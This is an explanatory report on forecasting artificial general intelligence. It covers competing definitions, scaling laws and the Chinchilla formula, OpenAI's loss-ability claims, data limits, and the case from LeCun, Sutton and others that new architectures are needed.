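# Uncertainty about the compute and architecture needed for artificial general intelligence

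## What is being forecast, and the terms the debate uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. Forecasts of its arrival run from the next year or two into the next century. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how much computation and working memory such a system requires, and about whether the designs AI companies already use are adequate or lack some idea that nobody has had yet.

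Some forecasters nonetheless express little uncertainty about their dates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in a company statement after a February 2025 summit in Paris that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, "and almost certainly no later than 2030". A month earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he had predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026–2027.

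Amodei's target is higher than AGI in the sense above. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also wrote there, four months before the Paris statement, that there were ways it could take much longer.

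He has restated the forecast several times since. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he put 90% on reaching the goal within ten years and had a hunch, about 50/50, that it would take one to three. He added, "We don't have that now." By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) thought powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the fitted formulas that link computing power to performance, held for another year or two. That points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, roughly a year later than the date he estimated in January 2025.

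A one-year slip is small. It is harder to work out what someone would need to know to say "almost certainly no later than 2030", and doing so requires some specific terms.

### How developers build a large language model

The systems in this debate are mostly large language models, programs that predict text. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download.

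A model's architecture specifies which numbers the computer combines and in what order. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, a stack of layers in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens into the calculation for the current one. Each layer of gpt-oss has 64 attention heads. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then sets the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers used in the calculation. The parameters start as random values, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

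Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets problems whose results a program or a person can score, such as a mathematics question or a piece of broken software to fix. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Companies mostly scaled up pretraining until 2023, and Amodei dates the shift to reinforcement learning for reasoning to 2024.

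A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so anything it can use about the current job has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. For gpt-oss the limit is 131,072 tokens, or around 100,000 English words. The parameters are the same after a session as before it, which is a large part of why people disagree about whether present designs can learn a job the way a new employee does.

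### Compute, loss and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10,000 chips finish the run in about seventeen days.

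An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because their estimates of the compute needed for AGI differ by factors too large for percentages to be useful.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If that probability rises to one half, the loss falls to 0.69. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample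 of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling at a rate of 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.156 means that the typical probability on the correct token rises by about 17 percent.

Loss is a precise measure, but it leaves a lot out. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. There is also no accepted formula for turning a loss into a list of jobs a model could do.

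Effective compute is an attempt to measure progress in hardware and algorithms on one scale. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less calculation, and Amodei calls this saving a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of two, reaching a coding score that used to take $10 million of training takes $5 million. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference year. Suppose a company's 2025 training run uses ten times the physical compute of its 2023 run, and algorithms improved fourfold in each of the two years. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 10 × 4 × 4 = 160.

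The factor of ten can be checked against records, but the factor of 16 is a rough estimate. It assumes that algorithms improve fourfold a year, which was Amodei's guess in early 2025. His team's 2020 paper had put the gain at about 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, total growth over the two years would be 28-fold rather than 160-fold. A multiplier also makes sense only if the old method would eventually have reached the same result with more compute. If no amount of compute would have given the old method an ability, the idea that makes that ability possible has no multiplier.

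### Three unknowns

In these terms, a forecast of AGI depends on three unknowns: how much effective compute AGI needs; which architecture, data and training methods it needs, and whether they all exist; and how fast the supply of compute and of these other ingredients grows.

If present methods already contain every ingredient AGI needs, the wait in years is log(R/E) / log(g), where R is the effective compute required, E is the amount in use today and g is the factor by which it grows each year. If AGI requires a thousand times today's level, it is three years away at tenfold annual growth and about five years away at fourfold growth. If it requires a million times today's level, the waits are six years and about ten. If an ingredient is missing, the formula can't give a date, because the wait then depends on when somebody finds it.

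Amodei has addressed each unknown. On quantity, he gives a minimum of millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, without showing the calculation. A minimum can rule out an early date, but his stronger claim, "no later than 2030", requires a maximum. On ingredients, he told Patel that pretraining, reinforcement learning and what a model picks up within its context window "may just be enough", then added, "I don't know for sure". On growth, he guesses that algorithms improve fourfold a year, on top of rising spending.

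Amodei's confidence seems to come less from this sum than from a trend. In the same interview, he described models progressing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student and then to doctoral and professional work, about as fast as he had expected. Someone can extrapolate from that trend without knowing what AGI requires, but only if the trend continues. Amodei called that continuation "not certain" in a January 2026 passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though he thought a decade-long record supported it.

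### Which AGI?

All this assumes that everyone means the same thing by the target. They don't, and the wording alone can move a date by decades.

The best demonstration comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024; journal version October 2025), which reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It did not reach 50% until 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour.

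The two dates are 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents to the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work, or the time firms take to adopt machines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, interpret the later date as including economic deployment. But the question told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

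The form of the question also had a big effect. Researchers put machines that beat humans at every task 17 years away when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for the chance by certain fixed years. People with a firm view of what AGI requires should not shift that much, so these medians are weak evidence about those requirements. The answers also predate the turn to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

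Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in use, and the choice among them changes what a developer has to supply. Their own definition, which is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Because the definition says "most", a system can fail at some jobs outright and still qualify. It can also use a strong ability to make up for a weak one, for instance by keeping written notes in place of a memory. The survey's definition is stricter because it covers every task and requires the system to work "more cheaply", so the cost of running the system matters as well as the cost of training it. Amodei's definition of powerful AI goes further by including millions of fast copies, which require hardware to run however clever each copy is.

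In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, based on the tests psychologists give people, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4% to the full 10% between the two models, but long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain new information, scored zero for both. A model that was perfect at the other nine abilities would score only 90%, so this definition requires durable memory, while the economic definition treats it as one of several useful but optional abilities. Both models have since been replaced by their makers, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the measure does not directly predict automation.

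The researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure of intelligence and defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, more training data could improve a model's results in every profession without bringing it nearer to AGI, if it still needed far more examples than a person to learn something new. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based definition. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did not support it, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful as an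 illustration than as a measurement.

Some scholars think that AGI already exists. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who argue that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these. They also object to industry standards such as perfect reliability or instant learning, which are stricter than those anyone applies to an individual person. If they are right, the compute requirement for AGI is known, because companies have already used that much. Amodei, one of the most bullish forecasters, told Patel at around the same time that he did not believe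 "we're basically at AGI".

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences over how to define terms like these do not fully explain the dispute over dates, because people with similar training, working in the same organisations from the same data, still reach very different dates after agreeing on a definition.

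## The case that scaling is enough

The claim that scaling is enough has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, a developer could eventually reach AGI by keeping today's design and increasing the model size, training text and compute. The loose version holds that today's transformers, pretrained on an enormous body of text, are an adequate foundation, and that the rest would come from reinforcement learning, tools, better data and the engineering improvements companies already make every year.

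Most people who defend scaling now defend the loose version. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the argument as a debate between a fictional believer and sceptic, who both discuss "LLMs++" rather than plain language models. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the whole approach would fail. The loose version is harder to support because most of the precise evidence for scaling concerns the strict version.

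### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The case starts with "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that the same pattern had recurred throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then progress stalled and a cruder method that used far more computation overtook it. In chess, programs full of human strategy lost out to the massive search that beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go two decades later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation, which lets any method that can use more of it keep improving. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could do so without limit.

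Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" advises researchers to choose methods that scale. It doesn't imply that no new architecture will be needed after the transformer, which was itself new in 2017. Sutton now doubts that language models lead to AGI.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the stronger claim in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), a response to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with more than a hundred times as many parameters, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without being specifically trained to do so. Gwern's strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict all that data.

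The reasoning is that a model has to learn harder things to keep lowering its loss. A small model learns spelling and common phrases, and a larger one adds grammar and facts. The remaining errors are on tokens that nobody could predict without following an argument or keeping track of what each character knows. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has used the example of a detective novel, where predicting the murderer's name on the last page requires understanding the book (retold in DoNews' *Why Has Perplexity Become the Yardstick for Recursive Self-Improvement?*, 2026, in Chinese). If so, a small drop in loss when loss is already low may matter more than a large drop early on.

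Patel's believer also argues from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Evolution may therefore have produced human intelligence mostly by enlarging an existing design. But she also found that larger rodent brains have far fewer neurons than their mass would suggest. Primates could benefit much from larger brains only because their brain design scaled well, and we can't tell from the analogy whether the transformer is that kind of design.

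### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, every tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same percentage, which for compute was about 11%. Making the network deeper or wider at the same total size made little difference. These results are the best evidence for the strict version of the scaling hypothesis, because loss depended much more on the amount of parameters, text and compute than on the details of the design.

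Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022). After training more than 400 models, they found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion rather than 280 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion). Chinchilla did better on most tests.

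Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because even a perfect reader can't always know the next word. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

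The table below starts with Chinchilla and multiplies both its parameters and its training text by ten, then by ten again. Each step takes 100 times the compute.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from finite model | Loss from finite text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the parameters and text | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
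| 100 times the parameters and text | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The avoidable part of the loss, everything above E, roughly halves with each step, from 0.247 to 0.124 to 0.062. More compute keeps reducing the loss, but each halving takes a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

The constants are less certain than their precision implies. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in "Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" (2024), reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their fit puts E at about 1.82 and gives losses of 1.97 and 1.89 for the first two runs in the table. The table's figure of 1.81 for the second run is just below their value of E, so if they are right, no amount of scaling would get this design to 1.81 on this text. Their correction still supports increasing parameters and text together,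 but it changes the estimate of how much further the loss can fall.

A bigger gap in the case is that the formula has no term for ability. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the typical probability on the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. Nobody can tell from those figures whether the better model could run a laboratory or draft a contract. Even test scores are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the reason to how multiple-choice tests work. A model gets a question right when it puts more probability on the correct option than on any other. Its score therefore depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong options, which changes much less predictably with scale than the overall loss does.

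### Intelligence as compression

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist at OpenAI, tries to connect a model's loss with its ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He grants that modern AI looks like a collection of techniques for particular skills, but he thinks these techniques mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

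Prediction and compression are the same task. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10 bits. To compress text it has never seen, a model must have found regularities that hold beyond its training data. DoNews compares this to how Kepler and then Newton reduced decades of planetary observations to a few lines of mathematics.

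In this form of the loose version, the ingredients are not equally important. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka makes a similar distinction in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), where he writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. If he is right, reinforcement learning and tools can achieve a great deal, but they can achieve more with a better base model.

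Patel's sceptic answered the compression argument three years before Pachocki's essay. The sceptic argued that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing it afterwards didn't make him more intelligent. In a language model, the training procedure does the compressing and produces the model, so a low loss would be evidence of a powerful procedure but would leave open whether the model can discover regularities for itself. The believer replies that scaling can work without a theory of why, just as engineers had working steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics. Since then, AI has produced proofs that had eluded mathematicians, including one of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which makes it harder to maintain that models only store what training found.

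### Do loss levels predict abilities?

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and matched some of them to abilities. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, with its own way of splitting text into tokens, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.

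If these pairings of loss and ability held generally, they would give forecasters much of the information they lack. Forecasters could use a scaling law to predict the loss for a given amount of compute, then use the pairings to predict a model's abilities from that loss.

So far they only describe results that were already known, since Pachocki knew what each model could do when he placed it on the scale. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but DoNews reports that Pachocki does not know which abilities to expect there and thinks OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, the company's models would go from 0.76 to that window in about five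 or six months. The prediction may therefore be tested soon, but it would be hard to prove wrong because it names no ability.

Some pairs of models also break the pattern. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures from Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, for two OpenAI models with almost the same loss, about 0.904. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason, scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and o3, which came out two months later, beat it on many benchmarks despite a worse loss of 0.902.

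Over the longer period from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, DoNews calculates from Pachocki's data that loss fell by only 0.025. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after the base model and from the move to reasoning models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence more than doubled with hardly any change in loss. The strict version is therefore wrong about how AI improved from 2023 to 2025.

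Loss may still matter. OpenAI's models with lower losses mostly came later, so they also benefited from newer reinforcement learning methods, and a chart of one company's models can't separate the two effects. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Aether, tried to separate them in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier* (2026). He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the losses of their base models on text newer than any of their training data. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date.

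The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in the base model's loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and release date is a proxy for every other kind of improvement. Even so, this is better evidence than the list of thresholds, and it supports a middle position in which a lower loss goes with more ability but falls well short of determining it.

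Ivanov also gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary English, because Z does occur there, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect.

The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a code test. Ivanov's result was similar on code and on web text, which somewhat weakens that objection.

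Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of date. Testing the strict version requires that chart, because a curve that falls over time doesn't show how much of the fall came from scale.

A comparison across companies would be a fairer test of Pachocki's thresholds. According to DoNews, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that the base model of Microsoft's MAI-2 has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's sample. This can be compared directly with GPT-5.2's loss of about 0.885 because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. If loss determines ability once other training is equal, a reasoning model built on MAI-2 with similar methods should clearly outperform GPT-5.2. Testing this prediction could show that the thresholds are wrong.

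Another unknown is the unpredictability of the text itself, E in Hoffmann's formula. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Discloses Internal "Perplexity" Data for Large Models* (in Chinese) that Pachocki admitted nobody knows how low the loss can go, and said that small reductions near the limit may bring large gains in intelligence. Such gains would fit Gwern's point about late improvements. They also make extrapolation harder, because forecasters can't tell how close today's models are to the limit.

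### When the text runs out

The strict version needs more text at every step, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In "Will we run out of data?" (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text. If the trends of the time continued, they expected developers to be training on the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

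Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the limit of 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Hoffmann's formula, with its original constants, gives this model a loss of about 1.74. A larger model trained on the same text would have a slightly lower loss, but the text term would stay at 0.036, so the loss could not fall below about 1.73. The limit would put AGI out of reach only if AGI needs a lower loss than that, and nobody knows what loss it needs.

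Patel's sceptic thought that far more data was needed. He roughly estimated that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would use almost 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, about 2,000 times Villalobos's estimate of the stock. Patel assumed a smaller stock and put the shortfall at 100,000-fold. On either figure, modest gains in data efficiency would not close the gap.

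The believer replies that models can generate their own training data. If a model solves a hard programming problem once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can raise that to ten and then ninety without a human writing the solutions, and the developer then moves on to harder problems. The sceptic answered in 2023 that nobody had shown this to improve a model's underlying abilities rather than draw out abilities it already had.

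That objection was fair in 2023 but is much weaker now. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's index came from training after the base model. For forecasting what AI can do, it matters little whether o1 was only drawing on knowledge GPT-4o already had, as Pachocki comes close to saying when he talks of harnessing. OpenAI's loss curve also supports the scaling side. It fell fastest in 2026, the first year of Villalobos's window, so it does not yet show any shortage of text.

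The reply is weaker for work that is hard to score. A program can check a proof or run software thousands of times an hour, but it may take years to find out whether a company chose the right strategy, and even then there is only one result to learn from. Human text contains many examples of good and bad judgement on such matters, so it would still be a setback if the supply stopped growing.

### How far the trend can carry a forecast

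The remaining objection is that a regularity can hold for a long time and then stop. The believer's evidence that this one will continue is strong but limited. OpenAI reported that it had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the believer saw no reason why it wouldn't do so over the next eight. Sarma and colleagues also count the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value.

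Kaplan and colleagues cautioned in their 2020 paper that their scaling curves for compute and data contradicted each other if extended far enough, so at least one had to fail. They estimated that the curves would cross at about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and conjectured that this point might mark the best performance a transformer language model could reach. Developers have since trained models with well over 10²⁴ FLOP, and performance has kept improving. The paper's recommended balance between parameters and training text failed first, and Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it within about two years.

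This episode should reassure people who expect scaling to continue, since a predicted ceiling turned out to be an error in the fit. But it gives less reason to trust precise extrapolation, because the researchers who knew the law best could not tell from their own data where or how it would fail. The sceptic compares the worst case to trying to fly an aeroplane to the moon by adding jet fuel. The pilot could not foresee that failure from a smooth curve of altitude against fuel.

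The well-tested curves cover only part of the loose version. They predict a base model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training text. If around half of recent progress came from elsewhere, as Ivanov's estimate suggests, a forecaster who extends the loss curve is extrapolating only part of that progress. Reinforcement learning has improved models quickly, but no public formula for its gains has a comparable record over so many orders of magnitude.

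The loose version is also hard to refute. Its supporters count reinforcement learning for reasoning as an incremental improvement, though someone in 2021 could reasonably have called it a missing idea. If they classify each addition only after it has worked, no evidence can count against their view. They could avoid this by specifying in advance, for instance, an ability that today's models lack, the date by which they expect models to have it, and the kinds of change that would still count as incremental.

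## The case that new ideas are needed

Most researchers who think AGI needs new ideas accept that scaling has worked well so far, and many expect it to keep improving language models. They doubt that these improvements will lead to general intelligence, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is a model of the physical world, Richard Sutton and David Silver think it is learning from experience, and Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao think it is symbolic structure. Ilya Sutskever thinks models generalise badly, but has not said publicly how he would fix that.

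### LeCun: a model of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. In July 2026 he explained at the RAISE conference why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He gave more reasons in Seoul in October, which ITHome reported in *“AI Godfather” Yann LeCun: Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026, in Chinese). He said any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but he thinks most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

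Comparing a few hours with millions of miles leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move. That is part of LeCun's point, because the teenager learned most of this by watching and acting, and very little by reading.

His technical objection is that predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is feasible because there are only a couple of hundred thousand tokens. A model can't do this for every possible next frame of a video, because even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. A network can instead output one frame and learn to minimise its average error, but then it tends to produce a blur, because it averages many possible frames into one that matches none of them. The network also has to use much of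 its capacity to predict details such as the movement of individual leaves.

In 2022, LeCun proposed an alternative called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training starts with a video clip, x, and a later or hidden part of the same video, y. One network, the encoder E, turns x into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second encoder, E′, does the same for y. A third network, the predictor P, predicts the second embedding from the first. The training program measures the distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y) and adjusts the networks to reduce it. The system never has to reproduce pixels or words, so the embedding can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves, and keep the position and speed of an approaching car.

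A system with this design can make perfect predictions without learning anything if both encoders output the same numbers for every video. Meta's versions avoid this by making the second encoder a slow-moving average of the first, so training can't directly adjust it to make the task easier.

A robot can plan with such a model once the predictor also takes a proposed action as input. The robot encodes a picture of the goal, tries many action sequences inside the model, and picks the one whose predicted embedding comes closest to the goal's. It takes the first action, then plans again from what it sees. Meta did this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects that the model had not seen.

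That is good evidence that JEPA works for short physical tasks, but it is less clear that scaled-up language models can't learn a world model of their own. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes two experiments with mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal activity contained nonsensical routes. Predicting tokens can evidently produce a model of the world, but good predictions don't guarantee that the model is accurate.

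LeCun has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, that is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for one of 10,000. The formula assumes that a wrong token can't be corrected later. Reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they regularly reach correct results after tens of thousands of tokens, so the argument is weaker now than when he made it.

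Driving and robotics are also quite different from the cognitive work in this report's definition of AGI. LeCun's supporters reply that an office worker who has to "launch in a new market" also needs a model of cause and effect to break the goal into steps. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown a JEPA model planning anything like that. World models would probably need scaling too. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", and the first-person video they need is harder to collect than text. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to work on world models and has no plans for revenue.

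### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

Sutton objects that language models learn what people would write instead of learning from the results of their own actions, as animals do. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Dwarkesh Patel says Sutton concludes that language models can't learn on the job, so a new architecture will be needed however far companies scale the present one.

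In 2026 Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but estimated that the fluent use of language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also described them as a positive example of his bitter lesson, because they can absorb enormous amounts of computation, and a negative one, because they rely on a finite stock of human writing that will eventually hold them back.

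Sutton thinks the usual answer, that companies can generate more data, is a mistake. He bases this on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far too complex for any one mind or simulation to capture because it contains many other agents, each about as complex as the learner. Every agent therefore has to work with approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed adds that people still decide which synthetic data is worth generating. For example, an expert would have to work out what data a drone needs before it could learn to navigate by echo like a bat.

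The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers built those simulators and kept correcting them against the real world, and that he would rather have the agent do the correcting. This plausibly explains why simulation is expensive, but it doesn't show that simulation fails. If AI takes over more of the engineering, the reliance on human engineers will also be less of a limitation.

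Sutton's proposed design, Oak, is meant to build its own abstractions. The abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, describes five steps. A household robot, for example, would construct a feature from its sensor data, such as whether a door is open, and set itself the subtask of making that feature true. By trial and error, it would learn a skill, which Sutton calls an option, for opening doors. It would then learn a model of what happens when it uses the skill, and finally plan with "open the door" as a single move. The results provide material for new features, so the robot could work up from muscle-like movements to trips across town.

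Oak is still incomplete. The blogger galtay recorded Sutton's estimates of progress on its parts, which range from "Seems done" to "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Sutton also told Huang that no AI system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. MuZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind published in 2020, is a counterexample. It learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by building its own model of each game and planning with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

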